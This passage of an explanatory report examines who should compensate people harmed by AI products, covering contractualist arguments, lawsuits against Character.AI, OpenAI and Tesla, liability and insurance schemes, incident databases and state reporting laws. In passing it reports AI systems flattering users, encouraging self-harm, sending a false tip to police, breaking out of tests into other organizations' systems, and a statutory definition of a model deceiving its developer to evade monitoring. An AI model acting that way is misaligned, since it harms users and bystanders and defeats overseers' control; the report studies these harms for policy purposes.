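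| | Paid to everyone at risk | Extra paid to each injured person | Average value per person at risk | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for the risk | $1 | Nothing | $1 | $10 million |
| Payment for the injury | Nothing | $1 million | $1 | $10 million |
| Payment for both | $1 | $1 million | $2 | $20 million |
| Double payment for the risk | $2 | Nothing | $2 | $20 million |

On the ex ante view, someone who cares only about average value has no reason to prefer being paid for an injury to being paid for the risk of one. After the accident, the airline could tell Jeb that it had already paid him his dollar and owed him nothing more. Endörfer calls this result callous and thinks it shows that the ex ante view is mistaken.

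Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that other people have a duty to help Jeb, whatever the compensation rules are. Endörfer answers that if this help is worth as much as full compensation, the ex post view would allow flights too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, which is that it forbids less. But if the duty covers only emergency care, Endörfer argues, Jeb is left without a prosthesis or his lost income, even though others could easily pay for them.

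A small extra payment would also answer the objection that people under the flight path would worry about being injured and not compensated. People live with one-in-a-million risks all the time without much worry.

A stronger reply is that most people are risk-averse. They would rather have $1 million after a disaster than $1 now, which is why they buy insurance. Endörfer argues that they would still prefer a large enough payment in advance, and he mentions $10,000, but much less might be enough. Suppose Jeb's lifetime resources are worth $1.2 million, and that an extra dollar matters to him in inverse proportion to what he has, a common assumption in economics. About $2.15 in advance would then be as good to him as the promise of $1 million after an injury. Paying everyone $2.15 would cost more than twice as much as compensating the ten injured people, but if millions of passengers shared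 the cost, none of them would have a serious complaint.

Paying for both the risk and the injury doesn't solve the problem either. As the table shows, paying everyone $2 has the same average value, so the ex ante view again gives no reason to insist on paying the injured.

Another possible reply is that, if insurers charged a fair price, Jeb could spend his dollar on a policy that paid $1 million for a lost arm. Giving him the dollar would then let him choose between cash and insurance, which seems much less callous. But this works only if people know the risk and can buy the policy, and a teenager who uses a chatbot can't do either.

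AI companies could argue that users are compensated in advance by a product that is useful and often free. On the ex ante view, that may be enough for a typical user. But some users face greater risks than others, and those at greatest risk may get no more from the product than anyone else. A user with a one in 1,000 risk of a $1 million injury would need a benefit worth $1,000. Bystanders such as the women whose photographs Grok edited got nothing in advance, so their treatment fails on both views.

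### Does the ex post view forbid too much?

The standard objection to the ex post view is that it would ban much of ordinary life. Aviation, road traffic and construction all injure people who gain less from them than they lose. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argues that it would be extremely burdensome to avoid everything that carries a remote risk to people who don't benefit.

Endörfer thinks compensation removes much of this difficulty. If compensation leaves Jeb no worse off than he would have been without the accident, the heaviest remaining burden falls on passengers who would lose their flights under a ban, so the flights may go ahead. He also applies the full-weight rule only when at least one injury is close to certain, so even ex post contractualists can discount serious harm that is unlikely to happen to anyone.

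Oddly, that threshold makes the need to promise compensation depend on how many people a single decision covers. In a town of 10,000 people, a one-in-a-million risk would be expected to cause 0.01 injuries, so the town could allow the activity without promising compensation. A thousand such towns could each do the same, although together they should expect ten injuries. A country of ten million people that made a single decision would have to promise compensation to allow the activity, even though each resident would face the same risk.

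Death is a harder case because no payment can restore the person's position. Endörfer allows a practice that kills people if it prevents more deaths than it causes. For example, ambulances may speed through traffic if they run over one person and save two who would otherwise have died. But if debris killed Jeb and a ban would only inconvenience passengers, the flights would have to stop. Endörfer accepts this and suggests that perhaps airlines shouldn't fly over homes, and perhaps authorities should permit building work only when they expect no worker to die. Many people will find that too strict, since it would stop most large construction projects.

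For AI, the result depends on what harm the product prevents. Driverless cars that save more lives than they take can pass the same test as ambulances. A chatbot with 800 million users would be harder to justify. A fatal failure that affects one user in 100 million would be expected to kill eight people, and saving users time on email can't outweigh those deaths. The company would have to show that its chatbot also prevents deaths, which nobody has done yet. It may well prevent some, perhaps by giving good medical advice or persuading people in crisis to get help.

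### Permission or repair

If compensation makes a risk permissible, a company can estimate the injuries its product will cause, set aside money to pay for them, and release the product without doing wrong. But if compensation only repairs a wrong, the company should not have taken the risk, and it may also owe the injured person an explanation and an apology.

Endörfer mostly uses "compensation" in the first sense, but he says some acts disregard other people in a way that money can't make acceptable. For example, nobody may point a six-chambered gun loaded with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger and then pay for the damage. He says the same of conduct that is discriminatory or threatens people's autonomy. Without this limit, compensation would become, in a phrase he quotes from the philosopher Peter Railton, "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends".

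A driverless car may brake hard for a child who runs into the road and still hit the child at low speed. Operating such cars may be acceptable if the company pays for injuries. X could not have made its photo editor acceptable by paying each woman whose photo it digitally undressed. GPT-4o's April 2025 update falls between these cases. Some flattery was bound to get through, but OpenAI released that version despite its testers' doubts, so anyone it seriously harmed can object to the decision to release it as well as claim compensation.

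After a death, a company can pay to replace the income that a family depended on, cover the family's expenses and acknowledge that it did wrong, but it can't compensate the person who died. Governments put a dollar value on preventing a death to help decide whether to build things like guardrails. The US Department of Transportation uses more than $13 million, a figure based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. It implies that removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about $13, not that $13 million makes up for the death of a child.

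### Is more owed to the person who taught the lesson?

Suppose two people suffer the same injury from the same fault. The company investigates the first case and fixes the fault for everyone, but learns nothing from the second. The first person could seem to deserve more compensation because the company and later users benefited from that injury. Courts sometimes reason similarly when one person gains unfairly at another's expense.

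A person whose injury teaches the company nothing has the same medical bills as a person with the same injury from whom the company learns, and did nothing to deserve less compensation. Whether the company learns from an injury depends largely on whether it was paying attention, so paying extra for instructive injuries would reward people for the company's diligence and penalize those it ignored. It would also make learning more expensive for the company.

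It is fairer to compensate equal injuries equally and to pay separately for any help the injured person gives. Companies already pay outside specialists who report security flaws, and they could pay injured users for the time they spend helping investigators review their conversations with the AI. Companies could also tell these users what changed as a result.

Someone injured after the company knows about the fault has a stronger claim to a larger sum, because the company can no longer say that release was the only way to find the problem. When a company knew about the fault, American juries can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish, to the compensation.

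### What harmed people have received

Most of the known payments are private settlements. In January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not publish the terms. Google was a defendant because of its close ties to Character.AI, whose founders it rehired in 2024 in a deal that Harrison Dupré puts at $2.7 billion. Google's involvement probably improved the families' chances of payment, because it could afford a settlement whatever happened to Character.AI.

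People with unresolved claims against Character.AI are in a weaker position. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). It wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), which generally means that people with old claims must seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. On December 2, the company announced that it had chosen a buyer for the app and that Disney would pay $20 million for a license and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The app's buyer offered $24.7 million in cash (The News International, 2026), plus other consideration, and the company values the full bid at over $32 million.

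The two cash payments come to $44.7 million, less than the stated debts. Character.AI was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). At that rate, it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and the end of December, when the sales are due to be completed. Injury claims are usually unsecured, so lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first.

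Injured people can object in bankruptcy court, but they need a lawyer who follows the case. A draft of the sale rules would have treated a creditor's failure to object as consent to the sale. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company removed that paragraph and that a minor identified as A.D. filed a statement through a guardian. The court is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8. The company says the buyer will not receive any accounts belonging to users under 18.

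The 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI have produced no publicly reported verdict, and the families of the Tumbler Ridge victims are still pursuing their own claims. Other companies also continue to face new suits. One alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

Some bystanders have received better compensation. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged in San Francisco. Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Both people could identify the specific event that harmed them and the date it happened.

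### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

The largest public award comes from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

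Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jurors put the total losses at about $129 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of those losses was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the award.

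The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Several outside groups filed arguments supporting Tesla that July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct wasn't bad enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce object that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would cut the total from $243 million to about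 $170 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the size of any final payment is still uncertain more than seven years after the crash. The verdict shows that a jury may hold a company partly responsible even when a user was plainly careless, which matters for AI companies that blame harm on misuse. However, chatbot cases seldom have both the physical evidence and the clear cause of injury that a car crash provides.

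### Obstacles in court

Injured people generally have to prove that the product more likely than not caused their harm. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people would have a mental health crisis in a given year without a chatbot, and that 15 in every 100,000 users have one. The chatbot then causes five of the 15 crises. If the statistics are the only evidence, each of the 15 people can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused their crisis. All 15 lose, and the company pays nothing for the five crises its chatbot caused. If 25 in every 100,000 users had a crisis, the chance would be 60 percent, and all 25 people could win, including ten whom the chatbot had not harmed.

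Conversations with the chatbot can strengthen an individual claim, especially if they show it encouraging a particular act. They can also contain the company's best defense, such as repeated advice to seek help. In suicide cases, American courts have traditionally treated the person's own decision as relieving others of liability, though they recognize exceptions. Comparing users with non-users is possible only if somebody collects the data, and a company that never studies whether an update harms people avoids creating evidence against itself.

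Companies may also claim immunity under Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from most lawsuits over content that someone else provided. This protection fits a website that hosts other people's posts better than a chatbot that writes its own answers, because it does not cover a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. The law is harder to apply when both users and the company contribute. Users wrote the personalities of many Character.AI bots, while the company's model wrote the replies. With Grok, users supplied the photographs and the requests, and xAI's software made the edited pictures.

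In the Garcia case, Character.AI relied on the First Amendment in its defense. The judge let the family treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its bots expressed. This helps people who can identify a design fault, such as missing age checks, more than people who object only to what a chatbot told them.

Terms of service can keep a case out of court. Many companies require American users to take disputes to arbitration, a private process with no jury and little chance of appeal. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate committee that Character.AI had tried to send her family's case to arbitration under terms that limited its liability to $100. The company denied claiming that limit in her case. Minors can often cancel these contracts, and bystanders never agreed to them, but a family may have to argue for months over who will hear the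 case before anyone considers the injury.

Most smaller claims are too expensive to bring. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, often a third or more, and pay for experts up front. Someone who lost $5,000 by following bad advice is unlikely to find a lawyer to take the case. Lawsuits therefore mainly compensate people with serious injuries and good records. Many private settlements also prevent others with the same problem from finding out what happened.

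### Who should pay

Legal systems can allocate these losses in several ways, and each gives companies a different incentive to test. Suppose a $2 million test before release would find a fault that would otherwise cause $5 million of harm. The test is clearly worth doing, but a company will save money by skipping it if it expects to pay less than $2 million to the people harmed.

| | Who pays | What injured people have to show | Effect on testing |
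|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company that was careless; otherwise the injured bear the loss | Carelessness and causation | Weak if carelessness is hard to prove |
| Strict liability | The company, and its customers through higher prices | Usually a defect and causation | Stronger, if people can prove causation |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, out of the company's premiums | Depends on the liability rule behind it | Good if careful companies pay lower premiums |
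| No-fault fund | Everyone who pays the levy | That the scheme covers their injury | Weak with a flat levy, stronger if the levy rises with claims |

#### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, the company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Skipping a $2 million test that would prevent $5 million of harm looks careless, so in theory the company runs the test to avoid paying for the harm. But if people can prove only a fifth of the harm, the company expects to pay $1 million and skips the test. And if the company did take reasonable care, people in Jeb's position get nothing.

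Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. If removing the need to prove carelessness raises successful claims to three-fifths of the harm, the company expects to pay $3 million and runs the test. The rule also gives a company a reason to release to fewer people at first, because every injury costs it money. If the company covers the cost by raising its prices, later users help pay for the harm to earlier ones.

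In many American states, strict liability for a product's design comes close to negligence in practice, because the person suing has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products that companies put on sale after December 9, 2026, explicitly cover software and medically recognized psychological harm. They also let courts presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. That would help with many of the problems in the chatbot suits.

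However, the European rules generally excuse a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This exception covers the same failures that are supposed to justify learning from deployment. If a company could prove that no test would have found a fault, it would have a good argument for releasing the product and a good defense against paying the people it hurt. The exception should be hard to use for known kinds of failure, because it depends on what anyone could have known. OpenAI could hardly have used it for GPT-4o's flattery, because researchers had been studying flattery in language models for years.

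#### Compulsory insurance

Liability rules can't compensate injured people if the company at fault runs out of money. Compulsory insurance guarantees that at least some money will be available. California requires companies that operate driverless cars to show that they can cover $5 million in damages. Under a British law of 2018, when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This way, the injured person doesn't have to wait while companies argue about whose software was at fault.

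An insurer can also make testing worthwhile before anybody is hurt. If it charges $3 million less for a product that has passed the $2 million test, the company will run it. But insurers need past claims to set prices, and each new AI model may fail in new ways. Faults in a popular model can also injure thousands of people at once, and insurers prefer risks that don't all go wrong together. Some American insurers moved in late 2025 to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If insurance were compulsory but nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban, so a government would probably have to require only limited cover at first or provide some of the cover itself.

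#### No-fault funds and vaccines

A no-fault fund pays injured people without proof that anyone was negligent. The best-known American example is the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. Each dose is taxed 75 cents for every disease it prevents, so everyone who benefits from vaccination shares the cost. The program has paid out more than $5 billion and compensates roughly one person for every million doses.

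The program lists recognized injuries and the time within which each should appear, and someone whose injury matches the list generally doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The program also pays reasonable legal fees, even for many unsuccessful claims. In return, the 1986 law limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000, sets the payment for a death at the same amount, and restricts lawsuits against manufacturers.

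A separate American program for Covid vaccine injuries gives people one year to claim, pays nothing for pain and suffering, and doesn't cover lawyers' fees. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 Covid claims and had paid only a few dozen. Many of the rest may have been unfounded, but these rules also make claiming harder.

A flat tax gives a manufacturer no reason to run an extra test, because the manufacturer pays the same amount whether or not it does. That is tolerable for vaccines because regulators require large trials before approval. AI companies face no equivalent requirement for most products, so a compensation fund financed the same way that also protected them from lawsuits would remove one of their main financial reasons to test. A levy that rose with the claims against each company would restore some of that incentive.

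A list of injuries caused by chatbots would also be hard to write. The vaccine list relies on decades of medical research, and no comparable research shows which conversations cause a breakdown. An AI fund could more easily begin with harms that leave a clear record, such as sexualized edits of real photographs or arrests after a false match. People harmed by months of conversation would probably still have to go to court.

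#### Research injuries

Medical research is a closer model in one respect, because volunteers risk injury partly so that other people can learn. The Helsinki Declaration states that researchers must ensure appropriate compensation and treatment for those who are harmed. Countries differ in how far they follow it. For studies with more than minimal risk, American rules require researchers to tell volunteers whether compensation is available, but they don't require anyone to provide it. European rules on drug trials require countries to have a compensation system, often through insurance. In Britain, drug companies have long followed industry guidelines to pay for injuries in their trials without proof of negligence.

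When the sponsor or its insurer pays, the cost falls on the organization that designed the study, which gives it a reason to test more in the laboratory, start with few people and stop early. An AI company planning a staged release could similarly agree in advance to pay for specified injuries while access is limited. It could record who received which version and review the claims before widening access. With a few thousand users, it could also check on them directly instead of waiting for a lawsuit.

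A promise to compensate people harmed by tests of an AI agent would have to cover more people than the promises in most drug trials, which mainly cover the volunteers. A person who takes an experimental pill rarely injures a stranger as a result, but an AI agent being tested can send a false tip to the police or break into another company's systems.

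## Whether the harm produces a lesson

If nobody learns from an incident, a company can't defend the harm by pointing to what it taught.

### From incident to lesson

Six things have to happen before an incident at one company can protect the public from the same failure elsewhere. AI companies have recently fallen short on each.

| Step | What has to happen | An AI case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
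| Noticing | Someone sees that an AI system contributed to harm | Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police |
| Reporting | The information reaches people who can act on it | OpenAI staff discussed the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, but the company did not tell the police |
| Tracing the cause | Investigators find out why it happened | Nobody has established which long chatbot conversations cause a breakdown, or how |
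| Fixing | The developer removes the cause | Grok still made sexualized pictures after X restricted it |
| Testing against recurrence | Someone checks that the fix works, including in later versions | Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA identified came after the reported fix |
| Sharing | Others who could repeat the failure learn its cause and the fix | Several developers' models had broken out of tests before OpenAI's case prompted them to look |

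A chain like this can fail often even when each step usually works. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 26 percent of incidents would get through all six. Making one step perfect would raise that to 33 percent. In practice the steps are linked, because a dramatic failure is easier to notice and gets more engineers assigned to it. Companies therefore probably learn most from failures that are sudden and public, and least from those that hurt a few people slowly.

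### How companies responded to 962 incidents

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped it would help AI developers avoid one another's mistakes, as accident databases had helped airlines. Richards and colleagues examined how far it had succeeded. They downloaded the database on March 10, 2025, when it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, mostly news articles. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed and by whether the developer and the "deployer", the organization that put the system to use, were known. Then they read all 638 reports about the 48 incidents that the database's editors had marked as having a response. Finally, they grouped similar incidents to see which kinds drew a response.

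The editors tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five met the database's definition of a response as a public acknowledgment by the company or person responsible. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, lawmakers and other outsiders. Some included companies' remarks to journalists, which often blamed someone else. For example, after a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said customers could tailor it.

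The official responses included Microsoft's post about Tay, a report on a security robot that hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center, and Google's statement about inaccurate historical pictures from its Gemini chatbot. In all of them, the companies said they would learn and improve. According to Richards and colleagues, none explained what it had learned or would do differently.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9 percent of the total but 29 percent of those with a response. In these cases the public responded, rather than a developer or deployer. When fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organized,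 the police investigated, and state and federal lawmakers proposed new laws.

Companies also seemed to do more when a regulator had authority over the harm or when the injured party was another organization. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay abused Twitter users, but when one of its systems harmed an organization, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it comes from only a handful of cases.

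This study suggests that companies don't use the database to share lessons, since none appears to have submitted a response itself. It doesn't show that companies explain only five failures in a thousand, because the editors began tagging responses in 2023 and can tag only what somebody submits. Google published a fuller explanation of the Gemini pictures within days of its first statement, and OpenAI published its detailed account of GPT-4o's flattery after the researchers had downloaded their data.

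News coverage limits the database in other ways. The number of reports per incident ranges from 1 to 58, but this doesn't measure public interest, because a few prolific contributors supply many of the reports. One contributor said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing or they ran out of time. News articles also rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid repeating the mistake. Richards and colleagues cite one exception, the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Another researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk from that crash because official investigators had published their findings.

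### The same failure at different companies

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, list failures that happened again after the first had become public:

| Failure | Earlier case | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Image software labels Black people as apes or other primates | Google, 2015 | Meta, 2021 |
| A chatbot abuses minorities | Microsoft, 2016 | Scatter Lab, a South Korean startup, 2020 |
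| A driver-assistance system hits a stationary vehicle | Tesla, 2018 | Tesla, 2022 |
| Software recommends dangerous or violent videos to children | YouTube, 2017 | TikTok, 2021 |

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, several of them into emergency vehicles. Families have accused Character.AI, OpenAI and Google of running chatbots that encouraged teenagers toward suicide or helped them plan it, but the companies have not lost any of these cases at trial. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' systems during security tests.

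Feffer and colleagues blame such repeats largely on engineers not knowing about earlier harms. That may explain some of them, but Google's mistake in 2015 made headlines around the world, and people at Meta had very likely heard of it. They had no solution to copy, because Google had only prevented its software from labeling anything as a gorilla. This hid the error, but nobody learned from it how to build software that didn't make the same mistake.

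Similar failures can also have different causes. Microsoft's Tay repeated abuse from users who were trying to corrupt it, while Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot on people's private messages. A filter against coordinated trolling would have helped Microsoft but probably not Scatter Lab. These lists therefore show that known kinds of failure recur, but not that a company could have prevented its own failure by studying an earlier one.

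They don't show how often failures recur, either. Measuring that would require knowing how much people use each product and having a consistent way to decide when two incidents have the same cause. Nobody has published such a measure across companies.

### What many small complaints can reveal

Incident databases are designed for events serious enough to describe individually. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for harms that become visible only when many people describe them. Anyone affected by a particular AI product could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, and would commit to acting on certain ones. The researchers know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

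Learning from incidents is appealing because many reports together can reveal a problem. For example, a chatbot's maker might normally get 20 complaints a week that the chatbot urged someone to stop taking medication, then get 45 in the week after an update. No single complaint would prove anything, since some users will have misunderstood the answer. But if complaints arrive independently, chance alone would produce 45 or more in only about one week in a million, so the company should investigate at once.

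Dai and colleagues compare two American systems to show why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. This can help the person who complained, but the researchers know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns in the complaints. Health agencies instead check whether any side effects are reported unusually often after vaccination. Doctors had noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. Later analysis of the combined reports helped to show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

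When an update made GPT-4o too flattering, users posted funny or alarming screenshots on social media, and likes and reposts showed how many people had noticed the fault. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions after long use of ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the update, so it could not fully explain them, and rolling it back could not fully solve them. Dai and colleagues suspect that OpenAI responded less decisively to these accounts partly because they seemed like individual tragedies rather than a pattern. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and the delusions were also harder to fix.

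Reports are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because some people are much less likely to complain. If adults report one harm in 10 and teenagers one in 50, 20 reports from each group would mean 200 harms to adults and 1,000 to teenagers. News coverage can also prompt a burst of complaints about a problem that began months earlier. An administrator would have to allow for both, perhaps by contacting a random sample of users and asking about their experience.

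Who runs the reporting system also matters. OpenAI could check complaints about ChatGPT against its own logs and change the model, but it could also ignore an unwelcome pattern. An outside body would be harder to ignore and could accept reports from users' families and bystanders, but it would know little beyond what people sent in.

### How airlines share lessons

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported this to United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

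When AI companies keep the lessons of incidents to themselves, the same faults harm the public repeatedly. If five companies sell similar chatbots, and each discovers the same fault only after ten serious injuries, 50 people get hurt. If the first company had told the others, most of the remaining 40 injuries might have been avoided. A company can't defend those 40 by saying that the industry needed to learn, because the first company already knew about the fault. However, the first company has little commercial reason to tell the others.

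The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly because of the TWA crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

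When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board doesn't regulate airlines, so it can freely criticize the agency that does, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can turn a finding into an order that binds everyone who operates that type of aircraft.

Even this system can fail when the fix is inadequate. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA ordered airlines within days to give pilots new instructions. It did not yet require a change to the software that had pushed the plane's nose down. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157.

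Nobody investigates chatbot failures in this way. The company holds the conversations, decides whether to look into them and chooses what to publish. Driverless car crashes are handled more like this, since companies have to report them and federal regulators can investigate them. But Waymo's school bus recall did not oblige any competitor to check its own cars.

AI would also need a different kind of binding order. An aircraft type can fly for decades, so one repair can protect passengers for a long time. Because companies replace language models within months, a regulator would do better to require every developer to run a test based on the incident before each new release.

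### Reporting duties in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to report the most serious incidents to the state. Both apply to "frontier models", which developers have trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contain the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

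- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), resulting in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

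A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading its developer's or user's control.

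The European Union's AI Act sets a lower bar for harm, since one death or serious injury can be enough to require a report. But its main reporting rule covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan. A separate rule covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

| | Deadline for reporting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
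| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risks | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days in general, 10 after a death, 2 for widespread violations or disrupted critical infrastructure | Most rules for these systems postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | In force |

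The source for the high-risk system deadlines is AI CERTs, a training company. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates, which lawmakers adopted in June. The postponement may not move the reporting duty, but that duty will probably have little effect until companies have to treat their systems as high-risk. The same reform gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and ChatGPT fits that description.

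New York is still building the office that will receive its incident reports. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that hire in September. Registration for large developers opened on November 10, according to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws if passed.

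The two state laws mainly address the reporting step. A report to California has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to identify a cause, describe a fix or show that the fix worked. Neither state has to warn other developers. Both exempt the reports from public records laws and will instead publish anonymous summaries once a year. California must start in 2027 and New York in 2028. A competitor could repeat a failure many times before it appeared in a summary.

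Better sharing is possible without making every report public. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials would then learn about a danger, though someone would still have to tell the other developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but says California still needs to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

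### Harms below the thresholds

Most of the harm that AI has done to ordinary people would not trigger a report under the state laws. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is a single death and involves no weapon or autonomous crime. "Loss of control" has no minimum number of victims, but a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user is probably not out of control in the sense lawmakers intended. The women whose photographs Grok edited suffered no bodily injury. Facial recognition software that leads to a wrongful arrest is not a frontier model.

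The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a fault in a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the total would exceed the threshold of 50, but each death would probably count as its own incident, so the developer might never have to report any of them. Aggregated reporting could detect this kind of harm, but California's official channel for public reports covers only critical safety incidents.

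Lawmakers wrote these laws to give early warning of catastrophes, and a higher threshold keeps officials from being overwhelmed by minor complaints. The gap follows from that purpose, but it means a company can't cite SB 53 as proof that somebody is collecting the lessons from its users' injuries.

The European rules would require reports on more kinds of harm. A company could have to report a death that its powerful general-purpose model led to, even indirectly, although it might dispute that the model was the cause. Lost savings, a false accusation of cheating or a growing dependence on a chatbot would often still be too minor, or too hard to classify, to require a report.

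### Whether disclosure discourages candor

Companies have good reason to fear that a frank report will help the people suing them. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review, whereas a jury added $200 million in punitive damages to the Tesla Autopilot verdict. A company that expected a report to add $20 million to its legal costs would save money by staying silent, even if it were certain to be fined. Companies that disclose can also look worse than those that don't. After Anthropic published its models' unintended actions, the White House harshly criticized the company, while any developer that had never searched its own records attracted no attention.

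Keeping everything secret would harm people already injured, though, because they need the facts to learn what happened to them and claim compensation. Lawsuits also reveal failures that companies haven't disclosed. The public knows about the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged in Adam Raine's case because his parents sued.

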